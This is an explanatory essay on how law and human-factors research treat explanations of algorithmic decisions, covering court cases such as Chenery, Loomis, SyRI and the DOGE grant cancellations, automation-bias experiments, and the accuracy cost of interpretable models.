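The government argued that requiring a new decision was a useless formality, since the result would probably be the same. In dissent, Justice Kavanaugh argued that the rule limits what lawyers may argue in court and does not stop officials from adding reasons themselves. The Supreme Court's majority replied that "the problem is the timing, not the speaker". People can respond to a decision only if they learn the real grounds in time, and a reason first given during a lawsuit may be just a convenient position. The government had a point, since the managers in *Chenery* went through two rounds and still lost. But an agency that makes a new decision has to follow the proper procedure again and defend its new reasons in public.

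### The duty to state reasons in Europe

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights require EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) explains that the Court of Justice expects a statement of reasons to disclose the institution's reasoning "in a clear and unequivocal fashion". The Court treats a missing or inadequate statement as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance, so an institution can lose a case it might have won had it given adequate reasons. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), about a candidate for a job at the European Parliament, the Court held that the reasons must in principle arrive with the decision, and that learning them during the court case does not repair the omission. This rule is stricter than the American one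 about delivering the reasons.

The Digital Services Act also requires online platforms that remove content or restrict accounts to give "a clear and specific statement of reasons". Brandes examined 25 such statements, each from a different platform. In 18, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule the platform invoked. The sample is tiny, and a language model graded the statements before Brandes checked its grades. Still, it shows that a platform can fill in every field of a form without giving the user any reasoning to dispute.

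English law has no general duty to give reasons, although statutes and judges impose one in many situations. Its courts are also wary of reasons added after a decision. In *Ermakov*, a housing case of the 1990s, the Court of Appeal accepted that a council may use later evidence to clarify its stated reasons, but not to replace them. The legal scholar Jennifer Cobbe has studied how English judicial review applies to automated decisions. According to Brandes, Cobbe too distinguishes explanations from reasons, and warns that public bodies may offer justifications invented afterwards. Cobbe also notes that the official named as the decision-maker may need a way to show that they did not simply adopt the system's output.

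An official who signs two hundred refusals a day, with an AI-generated score beside each name, may have no reasons of her own for them. Even if her city can fully explain the scores, it might still be unable to show that she made any of the decisions herself.

### Applying the timing rule to a model

Under the American rule, then, an explanation may come after the decision, but it must give the grounds relied on when the decision was made. The city can write to the tenant a year after refusing him if the letter does this. Giving those grounds is easy if the city used a points table and kept both the table and his data.

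Review is harder when the model is opaque, because the city might not run an explanation method until the tenant sues. If the method correctly identifies what drove his score, the city is elaborating on what the model and his data had already determined, but a merely plausible account is a new reason. The judge can't tell the difference unless the city can show how faithful the method is to the model. If the city has retrained the model and deleted the old version, the method describes a model that never scored him. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of this for machine learning, so these are inferences from cases about people who wrote memoranda.

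Even a faithful explanation shows only what caused the model's output. If the tenant's postcode lowered his score, the city must still say why postcode is a proper ground for refusing a subsidy, and it should have settled that before it used the model. It can do much of this once for all applicants by writing down which factors the model uses, why each is relevant and why the threshold is where it is. For each refusal, it then only needs to show how those general reasons apply to the applicant's data.

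*Chenery* binds federal agencies, not private banks. Regulation B gives the refused borrower similar protection by requiring the lender to name the factors it actually scored.

### Reasons written by ChatGPT

A reason written down when a decision is made can still be useless to a court. Between 1 and 3 April 2025, more than 1,400 people and organisations received nearly identical letters cancelling their grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency. Two employees of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, were among the defendants in the case over the cancellations before the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026). According to SDNY Blog's *The Devil Made Me Do It Defense Rejected*, DOGE had given ChatGPT cursory descriptions of the grants and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), with a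 short explanation. Bloomberg (2026) reported that one of the employees testified that he had not defined DEI in his prompts and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

Judge Colleen McMahon ruled for the grant holders on 7 May 2026. She found that DOGE had no authority from Congress to make the decisions, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by choosing which grants to cancel based on their viewpoint. She ordered the government to withdraw the letters and permanently barred it from enforcing the cancellations, according to LCW's *Court strikes down grant terminations driven by DOGE review process*. The government had described ChatGPT as an intermediary, but McMahon answered that it was "the Government's chosen instrument" and did not excuse unconstitutional conduct, according to Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*.

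The plaintiffs also argued that the government acted arbitrarily by cancelling the grants en masse without considering each one (Minnesota Lawyer, *Judge rules DOGE's cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, 2026). Techdirt (2026) reports that McMahon accepted this argument too, but the law firms' summaries mention only the constitutional grounds and the lack of authority. The case is therefore a doubtful precedent on how well an agency must reason, but it is more useful as evidence of what can go wrong. A machine had written a rationale for each grant before the cancellations, so the government did not need to invent reasons later. But the government's own witness could not say what the decisive word in those rationales meant, and the plaintiffs used the classification to prove that the government had discriminated.

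### When no usable account exists

Houston's school district rated its teachers partly by a score meant to measure how much their pupils' test results had improved, and it could dismiss teachers with low scores. The software company SAS calculated the scores by a method it kept secret. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. The district did not check them, and it would not correct an individual teacher's score afterwards because recalculating it could change other teachers' scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge held that the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right, and let their claim of unfair procedure go to trial. He rejected their other claims, including the argument that the scores were too unreliable to use at all.

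The judge saw no need to make SAS disclose its secret method, since a court could instead stop the district from using it to dismiss people. The district settled before trial, paid $237,000 towards the teachers' legal costs and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on such scores as long as the teachers could not verify them.

A year earlier, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had accepted a secret method in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison had referred to his high scores on COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending. The company would not reveal how the tool weighted his answers to its questions. The court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the answers and public records the tool used, and because the judge had other reasons for the same sentence.

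Loomis got no remedy, but the court set conditions for later cases. Reports containing COMPAS scores must include a warning that the weighting is secret and that studies have raised concerns about the tool's treatment of minorities. Judges must also give independent reasons for the sentence. These conditions offer modest protection. Loomis could have found a wrong date of arrest by checking his answers, but not a wrong weight, and a judge who reads the warning still does not know how far to discount the score.

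In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a bill that let public agencies make more decisions by algorithm alone, before any individual had a complaint. The Council allowed this on several conditions. An agency must tell people that it used an algorithm and, on request, explain the algorithm's main features. If the agency can't describe how the algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not decide by algorithm alone. It must also control the system, and any changes to it, well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how the system handled their case.

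The Council concluded that agencies may not base individual decisions solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the agency's control and approval. As worded, this still allows an agency to use machine learning by training a model on past cases, testing and approving it, and leaving it unchanged while in use. The agency may not rely solely on a model that adjusts itself with every new application, because nobody could then say which rules it had applied to whom.

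Dutch authorities issued permits based on figures from AERIUS, software that estimates how much nitrogen a farm or building project will deposit on protected nature reserves. Environmental groups challenged permits for livestock farms. In May 2017 the Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, held that such software can be a black box to the people affected, which puts them on an unequal footing with the government. It required the responsible ministers to publish the choices, data and assumptions behind the software in full, in good time and without waiting for a request. The black-box argument led only to this duty to disclose. The court struck down the nitrogen programme two years later because it breached EU nature law.

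The Dutch government's SyRI system combined data from many agencies to pick out people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The state kept the risk model and its indicators secret so that fraudsters could not adapt to them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague said that it could not test the state's description of the system. It held that the legislation violated the right to private life because nobody could verify whether so large an intrusion was justified, and it declared that the rules on SyRI had no binding effect. The state did not appeal.

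### How much a person must be able to re-check

These courts wanted people to be able to check a decision but left open how thoroughly. German courts have argued about that question in speed camera cases. These cases are not judicial review, because the court itself must decide how fast the car was going, using the camera's figure as evidence. The courts accept a figure from an officially approved type of camera unless the driver can point to a specific error.

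In July 2019 the Constitutional Court of the German state of Saarland set aside a driver's speeding conviction and sent the case back, holding that the conviction violated his rights to a fair trial and an effective defence. The laser device that caught him, a Traffistar S 350, had kept the photograph and the speed but deleted the raw measurements from which it calculated the speed. The court reasoned that a driver who has to find an error needs some data to check. Courts in other German states mostly declined to follow the ruling.

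The Federal Constitutional Court has since taken a middle course. In November 2020 it held that a driver may in principle see measurement data that the authorities hold, even if the data are not in his case file. In June 2023 it declined to hear a driver's complaint that the authorities must use devices that store raw data, because he had not shown why a fair trial obliges the state to create evidence as well as share it. That is weaker than a full judgment against such a duty, but it leaves authorities with an awkward incentive to buy devices that store no raw data, since they would then have none to disclose. The counterargument is that official testing and calibration catch most errors before a camera reaches the road.

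Spain's Supreme Court went furthest on disclosure in September 2025, when it ordered the government to give Civio, a transparency foundation, the source code of BOSCO, a program that checks who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio had reported that the program rejected people who were entitled to the discount. Lower courts had refused access, citing security and intellectual property. BOSCO applies rules written by programmers, so someone who reads the code can compare them with the law. The numbers inside a neural network would be much less useful to Civio. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, earlier the same year, the Court of Justice preferred a short, intelligible account to a formula because it was thinking of one refused customer rather than an organisation with programmers.

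| Case | What people could examine | What the court required |
|---|---|---|
| *Loomis* | The tool's inputs and the score | Warnings, and independent reasons for the sentence |
| Houston teachers | The score | A meaningful way to verify it |
| AERIUS | The software's results | Publication of choices, data and assumptions |
| SyRI | Neither model nor indicators | A system that outsiders can verify |
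| Saarland | Photograph and speed | Raw data for a full re-check |
| Federal Constitutional Court | Data the authorities hold | Access to those data |
| BOSCO | A description of the program, without its code | The source code |

Only the Saarland court clearly demanded that someone be able to recalculate an individual result from its raw data, though the Houston judge came close. In both cases, a person could be punished or lose a job largely because of one number. In *Loomis* the score was one consideration among several, so the court was less strict. An organisation that can't predict which approach its own courts will take should be able to show how the model's output was calculated if its decision has no other basis.

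### Machine output as evidence in American courts

The United States may adopt a general rule for machine output at trial. The body that drafts the federal rules of evidence published a proposed Rule 707 in August 2025 and took public comments until February 2026. Under the existing Rule 702, an expert may testify only if her opinion rests on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. A party could avoid that test by presenting a program's output without an expert. Rule 707 would apply the same requirements to the output, except when it comes from a simple scientific instrument.

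Several judicial bodies, including the Supreme Court, would have to approve the proposal, and Congress could still block it. It could not take effect before December 2027, so for now lawyers have to argue from the existing rules. It also concerns reliability more than explanation. A party could perhaps get a model's output admitted by showing that the model performs well in tests on similar cases, even if nobody can explain how it reached this result. The other side would then need access to the tests, and probably to the model, to argue that this case is an exception.

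### Whether a record is enough

A complete file may satisfy a judge without helping the person affected understand the decision. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights gives people a right to a reasoned judgment and to see the material before the court. In *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) write that no case law yet settles how these rights apply when judges use AI. They argue that litigants who don't know how a system profiled them can't say whether it relied on correct and reasonable grounds, so their right to be heard means little. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) likewise treats understanding the grounds and having a meaningful opportunity to contest them as parts of procedural justice.

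The kind of explanation a person needs depends on why contesting a decision matters. On the utilitarian view that Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss, it matters because it corrects errors. The explanation must then be faithful, since a plausible but false one would lead the person to look for the wrong mistake. On other views, a court owes the person a chance to answer as a matter of respect, even if the answer changes nothing. Metikoš and van Domselaar lean towards a relational theory, under which it matters how a procedure treats people in their dealings with others, because this theory covers whether a right to an explanation works in practice.

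Grozdanovski (2024), in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, makes a similar argument about lawsuits over harm caused by AI. He studied two EU liability proposals, one since withdrawn by the European Commission, that would mainly have helped claimants find out whether a company had complied with technical standards. He argues that a fair trial also requires an explanation of how the system produced its harmful output, because otherwise the parties can't argue on equal terms. For example, if a car brakes for a shadow and the driver behind is injured, that driver can't learn from the camera's certificate what the software took the shadow for.

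One objection is that the law requires no more of people. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court disapproved of questioning a cabinet secretary about how he had reached a decision. Courts review the reasons an official states without examining her thought process, which is close to what Brożek and colleagues propose for machines. Human decisions are also not reliably better than those made by AI. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* points out that when one of thousands of officials is biased, correcting one of her decisions on appeal does little about her others, and that AI could improve accuracy where error rates are already high.

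The comparison is only partly fair, because American judges do look behind stated reasons when they have evidence of a pretext. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court refused to accept the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census, because internal documents showed that officials had decided to add the question first and looked for a reason afterwards. The challengers could discover this because people had left emails and could testify. A model leaves no emails and cannot testify, although engineers can rerun it with altered inputs, which nobody can do with an official. If the state does not allow such tests and keeps the method secret, as it did with SyRI, a person challenging a decision has less evidence to use than he would against a human official.

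Explanations also influence whether people intend to contest a decision. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine losing a court case in which the judge had used AI. Some read an explanation of how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. According to *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from UCD Smurfit School, the intention to appeal averaged 5.26 on a seven-point scale without an explanation, 4.46 with an explanation of how the AI worked, and 4.33 with an explanation of the recommendation. Confidence in the reliability of the process rose from 2.82 to 4.22. The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to people feeling that the court had treated them with respect.

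Courts may welcome fewer appeals, but we can't tell from these figures whether the people who gave up had received sound decisions. The release includes no comparison between sound and faulty decisions, which would show whether explanations help people recognise a case worth appealing. The general account of how the AI worked had nearly as much effect as the account of the recommendation, although it gave the losing party much less to check against his own case. The participants were also only imagining their loss. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of AI evaluations, found no study of the effects on people whose own cases went through an AI-assisted process in the UK justice system. Without such research, a court can't assume that its decisions have improved if appeals fall after it starts explaining its AI.

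## Testing whether a person can use an explanation in the time available

A judge reviewing a refused housing subsidy can take months over the reasons, but a nurse responding to a sepsis alarm has minutes. An explanation on her screen helps the patient only if she can read it, work out whether the alarm is right and act in time. A hospital can check this beforehand, first with simple arithmetic and then with an experiment.

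### The time budget

Let $T$ be the time between the system's output and the moment the decision takes effect. The time to spare, $S$, is what remains of it after four steps:

$$S = T - (t_{\text{compute}} + t_{\text{read}} + t_{\text{judge}} + t_{\text{act}})$$

The software has to compute the explanation, and the person then has to read it, judge whether the output is right, and carry out a different decision if it isn't. If $S$ is negative, the explanation comes too late to change anything, even if it is clear and faithful. The table uses illustrative figures and assumes the explanation is computed instantly, which isn't true of every method.

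| Decision | Time until effect | Read | Judge | Act | To spare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car brakes | 2 seconds | 3 seconds | 1 second | 1 second | −3 seconds |
| Sepsis alarm | 15 minutes | 15 seconds | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 6 minutes 45 seconds |
| Loan refusal | 2 days | 1 minute | 10 minutes | 3 days | about −1 day |

At 50 km/h, the car travels about 42 metres in the roughly three seconds the driver needs to read a twelve-word message. Under hard braking it would stop in about two seconds, before she finished reading. She could read the single word "pedestrian" much faster, but she would still have to look at the road to check whether there was one, which she could have done without the word.

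If the nurse is standing at the screen, she has enough time to read 60 words, replace a loose sensor, repeat the readings and phone the doctor. If she is with another patient and gets there eight minutes late, she is more than a minute short. The hospital should therefore start counting when the alarm sounds and include the time nurses usually take to reach the screen. The FDA treats time-critical software separately because of the same concern.

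The loan officer has plenty of time to read and judge, but a payslip she requests from the applicant arrives after the letter has gone out. The bank can fix this by delaying the letter. Her working day is a tighter limit. With 200 refusals to review in eight hours, she has 2.4 minutes for each. If each review takes eleven minutes, she would finish about 43.

### Whether explanations lead to better decisions

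A positive budget means only that someone has time to use an explanation. To test whether explanations improve decisions, researchers usually compare people who see only a model's output with people who also see an explanation. The early results were discouraging. In 2021 Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked online participants to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some participants saw the factors the model used and their weights, while others saw only its estimate. People who saw a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at deciding when to follow them. Seeing the workings also made people worse at spotting the model's large mistakes, probably because they had too much to look at.

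Bansal and colleagues tested explanations in the same year, on reviews and law-school admission questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but explanations did not improve their results any more than showing how confident the AI was. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right.

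In 2023 Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in *JAMA* in which 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases and X-rays. Some got help from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for instance to overdiagnose pneumonia in older patients. Its image explanations highlighted parts of the X-ray that had little to do with the disease, which should have been a warning. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73%. It fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw the biased output and by 9.1 points when they also saw the explanation, a difference too small to rule out chance.

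The following year, Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and explanations made no significant difference.

Later medical experiments have had more mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The second gain was not statistically significant.

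The best result for explanations comes from *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. One group worked without AI, and another saw a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4 with little or no explanation. A third saw GPT-4's five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification, and a fourth saw its step-by-step argument for a single diagnosis.

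| Experiment | Gain from output alone | Gain from output with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Jabbour, ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Jabbour, biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |
| Neurosurgeons, highlighted image | +5.2 points | +6.0 points |
| Spitzer, step-by-step argument | +5.0 points | +12.2 points |

The 7.2-point advantage of the step-by-step argument over the bare diagnosis is large, but some of it may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it produced the argument and in 75% when it produced only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues found no significant effect when they looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, although this also removed cases in which support could have made the most difference. Radiologists who saw the argument followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time, about as often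 as those who saw a diagnosis alone (25.0% to 30.6%), so the argument doesn't seem to have helped them catch more errors.

The arguments averaged 189 words and the standard outputs 63. At the driver's reading speed of four words a second, the arguments take about 47 seconds to read and the standard outputs about 16. A radiologist can usually spare the extra half minute, but someone who has to decide within seconds can't.

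### Automation bias

Under the AI Act, supervisors must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which leads to two kinds of error. People act on a wrong output despite having evidence against it, or they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues wrote suggested categories for mammograms and told 27 radiologists that a new AI product had produced them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, accuracy was 79.7% with correct suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. Among very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A hospital would not tolerate such frequent errors in a real product, so the figures show how strong the bias toward accepting AI suggestions can be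 more than how often it does harm.

An explanation can strengthen the bias by giving people a reason to stop looking for other answers. When GPT-4's first choice was wrong, the radiologists who saw its five diagnoses accepted that choice in 63% to 80% of cases, more than twice as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the radiologists stopped considering other diagnoses because the list looked complete. Fluent text has a similar effect. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied on the AI more when it explained its predictions. This was apparently largely because they accepted more of its wrong predictions, and their accuracy hardly changed.

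Many people barely read explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants spent much less time on the AI's suggestion and explanation when it agreed with their first choice. This saves time when both are right. But if the nurse and the software both mistake a loose sensor for a fast pulse, she is unlikely to study the one-line explanation that could have prompted her to check the sensor.

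### Decisions against the clock

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested how time pressure affects this bias. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate and explanations. In each round, half the images had a ten-second countdown. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum percentage of tumour cells needed for a laboratory test of the tissue.

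The AI reduced the experts' average error. But in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, it led experts from the right side of the line to the wrong one, and it led them the other way in only 29. The harmful changes were equally common with and without the countdown, but the resulting estimates missed the true value by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it.

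The experts also moved further towards the AI's figure when they had to hurry. Rosbach and colleagues measured this as

$$R = \frac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$$

where $I$ is the person's initial estimate, $A$ the AI's advice and $F$ the final estimate. Someone who first said 20%, saw the AI's 40% and settled on 30% would score 0.5. The average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. Because every AI estimate came with explanations, the experiment can't tell whether they made this better or worse.

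In medical emergencies, the advice may arrive too late. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), 35 trauma clinicians listened to recorded reports about injured children. The reports lasted 91 seconds on average, and the clinicians then had 30 seconds to finish deciding whether the child needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases, a screen listed the important findings as the clinician heard them. In others, it also showed the estimated risk and a recommendation after the report ended.

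The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with both findings and a recommendation as without AI. The findings alone brought no significant improvement. Yet in 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the clinician had answered and moved on before it appeared. After seeing a correct recommendation, clinicians switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 15 times and kept a wrong answer 51 times, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the recommendation. A designer could show it earlier, but the software would then have less information to base it on.

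Time pressure seems to favour whatever a person sees or thinks first. Mastrianni and colleagues describe one experiment in which people saw the AI's prediction at the start, and with more time they moved further away from wrong predictions. In another, people made their own decision first, and with more time they were more willing to replace it with the AI's recommendation. Neither experiment used experts.

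One way around the problem is to give explanations before a decision is needed. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, had 32 professional pilots choose an airport to divert to in an emergency. One version of their system recommended airports only once the emergency had begun. Another showed problems at nearby airports, such as a wet runway, throughout the normal flight. Pilots decided faster when they had this continuous information as well as recommendations. In terms of the budget, they had done much of the reading and some of the judging before $T$ began.

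The same idea works at sea if the software can predict far enough ahead. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that simulates a ship's course, detects when it will need to avoid another vessel and explains the manoeuvre in advance. It compares the proposed route with an alternative, for example by showing that the proposed one keeps a greater distance from the other ship. The four experienced officers who tried it valued this most in encounters with several vessels, but it could also add to their workload. A trial this small can reveal faults in the display, but it can't show that the display prevents collisions.

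Explanations for air traffic controllers raise the same problem of how much to show. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) had controllers watch two AI agents direct simulated traffic. One agent's display marked the aircraft that constrained its next instruction. The other also showed complete plans for the aircraft involved, which one controller called "a lot to interpret". *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) describes a display that lets controllers replay an agent's decisions step by step. It recommends using replay for reviews afterwards, because so much detail would burden controllers during routine work.

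Simple displays can make the work easier. Cartocci, Veyrié and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in air traffic control*, recorded the brain activity of 21 expert and student controllers. When the AI explained its solutions with heat maps, the controllers had a lower mental workload and were more willing to use it. But people who like using a tool may still not notice when it is wrong. In simulations with 34 controllers, Hilburn, Cocchioni and Bonelli varied how much explanation came with the advice and how closely the advice matched each controller's own style. The match affected how controllers responded to the advice, but the amount of explanation had no clear effect on its own.

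There is less evidence from cars. *When2Talk* (2026) lists timing, perceived risk and driving difficulty among the things that affect how people rate an explanation. *NARRATE* (2026) collected explanations of 2,050 driving events from 35 experienced drivers and instructors in Brisbane, some given while driving and others afterwards while watching a video. People mention what stands out under the pressure of driving and can elaborate afterwards. Such recordings could help engineers write shorter messages, but they don't show that a passenger who hears such a message could prevent a crash.

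### Whether oversight rules ask too much of people

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, used findings like these to argue against many oversight rules. In a 2022 paper he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Such policies allow an agency to use a risky algorithm on the assumption that an official will catch its mistakes. If officials can't do this reliably, the policy gives the public a false sense of security, and the official may be blamed for a fault in the software. Green therefore wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show by experiment that the planned oversight works. The public and its representatives would then decide whether to allow the algorithm.

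*Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) collects evidence that a more accurate AI doesn't necessarily help people make better decisions. In one experiment, people looking for fake hotel reviews were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with an AI that was right 86% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when it differed from the AI's. In another, 181 professional recruiters assessing job candidates did worse with an 85% accurate AI than with a 75% accurate one. They spent less time and effort on the candidates when the AI was more accurate.

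Defenders of oversight can reply that people need training and better tools. Zhang and colleagues report that displaying an AI's confidence has repeatedly helped people judge when to rely on it, but this works only if the confidence is lower when the AI is likely to be wrong. Forced pauses can help too. In 2021 Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to make decisions about healthy meals with an AI's help. Those who had to wait for its answer, ask for it, or decide for themselves first accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who simply saw an answer and an explanation, but they liked the system less. Mastrianni and colleagues note that such measures can lead people to reject correct advice. A pause also uses up time that the nurse may not have.

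The case for training is weaker than it looks, because most of the evidence is about experience rather than training. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI in Rosbach's study, and experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions in Dratsch's. But experienced recruiters did worse than others with the more accurate AI, because they tended to trust their own judgment over the AI's. Training would have to teach people when to trust the system, which is harder than teaching them to be sceptical.

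Another response is to give people a task they can do. Zhang and colleagues describe a proposal for sepsis software that suggests laboratory tests to reduce the uncertainty about a patient, instead of only raising an alarm. The doctor then bases her decision on the test results, which she can interpret without understanding the model. Buijsman argues that an opaque system is acceptable if people can explain the final decision without referring to the system. Both approaches need more time than an automatic braking system has, and Green's demand for evidence applies to them too.

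### Testing a particular system

An organisation can meet that demand with an experiment on the people who will use its system. It should randomly assign them to at least three groups, which decide without AI, with the model's output, or with the output and the explanation. These groups should work under the same time limits and interruptions as in practice. A fourth group with the explanation but no time limit helps distinguish a useless explanation from one that people had no time to use. The organisation should separately test any confidence display it is considering.

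Two error rates matter most. One is the share of wrong outputs that people accept, $a$, and the other is the share of right outputs that they overturn, $o$. If the model is wrong in a share $p$ of cases, and each decision is a simple yes or no, the share of wrong final decisions is

$$E = p\,a + (1 - p)\,o$$

In this invented example, a bank's model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 loan decisions:

| Who decides | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs overturned | Wrong final decisions |
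|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100 |
| Officer with output | 60 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 78 |
| Officer with output and explanation | 70 of 100 | 9 of 900 | 79 |

With the explanation, the officers accepted ten more of the model's errors and introduced nine fewer of their own, so the total rose by only one. The bank would have to ask which kind of error does more harm, and to whom.

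The formula also shows why review gets harder as models improve. If a model is wrong in 10% of cases and reviewers catch 40% of its wrong outputs, they reduce total errors only if they overturn fewer than about 4.4% of its right ones. If the model is wrong in 1% of cases, the limit drops to about 0.4%.

To see how people change their minds, *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. But asking for a first decision forces a kind of pause, which may make the results better than they would be in practice, unless people have to make a first decision there too. Rosbach and colleagues avoided the problem by collecting the unaided estimates two weeks earlier. Their 7% figure for harmful changes should not be used as a benchmark for $a$, because they divided the harmful changes by all the assessments,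 including those where the AI was right.

The main practical difficulty is finding enough wrong outputs. Each group needs to see about 350 of them for the test to distinguish reliably between acceptance rates of 60% and 70%, and more if each person judges many cases. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, each group needs at least 3,500 cases. Testers can plant extra errors in simulated cases, as Dratsch and Mastrianni did, but people who meet an error every few minutes may become more watchful than on an ordinary shift. The organisation should therefore keep measuring both rates after it introduces the system, along with how often people decide before opening the explanation.

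## Measuring what an interpretable model costs in accuracy

A bank that wants its loan officers to understand each decision could give them a model they can read, such as the points table, instead of adding explanations to a neural network. But if the table makes more mistakes than the network, it will wrongly refuse some applicants whom the network would have approved. The number depends on the data, and the bank can measure it for its own loans.

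### The trade-off and its critics

In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman gave models letter grades. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, got an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. A random forest, which combines the votes of hundreds of trees, got an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. Breiman thought that accurate prediction generally requires more complex methods.

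DARPA, the US defence research agency, used a chart to show the same idea when it announced its explainable AI programme in 2016. The chart showed deep neural networks as the most accurate and least explainable models, and decision trees as the least accurate and most explainable. Rudin objects that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. She also doubts that comparing a tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 is a fair way to judge interpretable models.

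Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables with meaningful columns, such as debt or late payments. She argues that when people prepare such data well, simple models often predict about as well as complex ones. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The bigger gains came from interpreting the models, finding errors in the data and training again.

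These projects are one researcher's, and a team could also use an interpretable model to clean its data and then train an opaque one on the result. But Rudin also points out that comparisons on clean data don't account for data-entry errors. COMPAS, the secret tool used in the *Loomis* case, needs more than 130 factors. If people enter each one wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of the questionnaires will contain at least one mistake.

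### What the theory predicts

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, avoid defining interpretability. They assume only that someone has decided which models count as interpretable, and ask what happens to the error rate if training has to choose among those. They split the error rate $R$ of a trained model $\hat{h}$ into two parts:

$$R(\hat{h}) = \underbrace{R^*(\mathcal{H})}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat{h}) - R^*(\mathcal{H})}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

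Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of models the bank allows, and $R^*(\mathcal{H})$ is the error rate of the best one among them. More data cannot reduce the approximation error. The estimation error arises because the bank has a limited number of past loans, so training usually picks a model other than the best. A very flexible network may fit coincidences, such as three defaulters whose accounts were all 41 months old.

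Allowing only interpretable models can never lower the approximation error, since the best model overall may be an opaque one. But it can lower the estimation error, because a simple model has fewer ways to fit a coincidence. Suppose the best possible network would be wrong in 8% of cases and the best possible points table in 9%. In this invented example, the estimation errors shrink with the square root of the number of loans, as a standard bound in learning theory suggests:

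| Past loans | Network | Points table |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 8% + 4.0% = 12.0% | 9% + 1.0% = 10.0% |
| 10,000 | 8% + 2.0% = 10.0% | 9% + 0.5% = 9.5% |
| 250,000 | 8% + 0.4% = 8.4% | 9% + 0.1% = 9.1% |

The table and the network would be equally accurate with 22,500 loans. A bank with fewer loans would make fewer mistakes with the table and a bank with more would make fewer with the network, so researchers who report opposite results may both be right about their own data.

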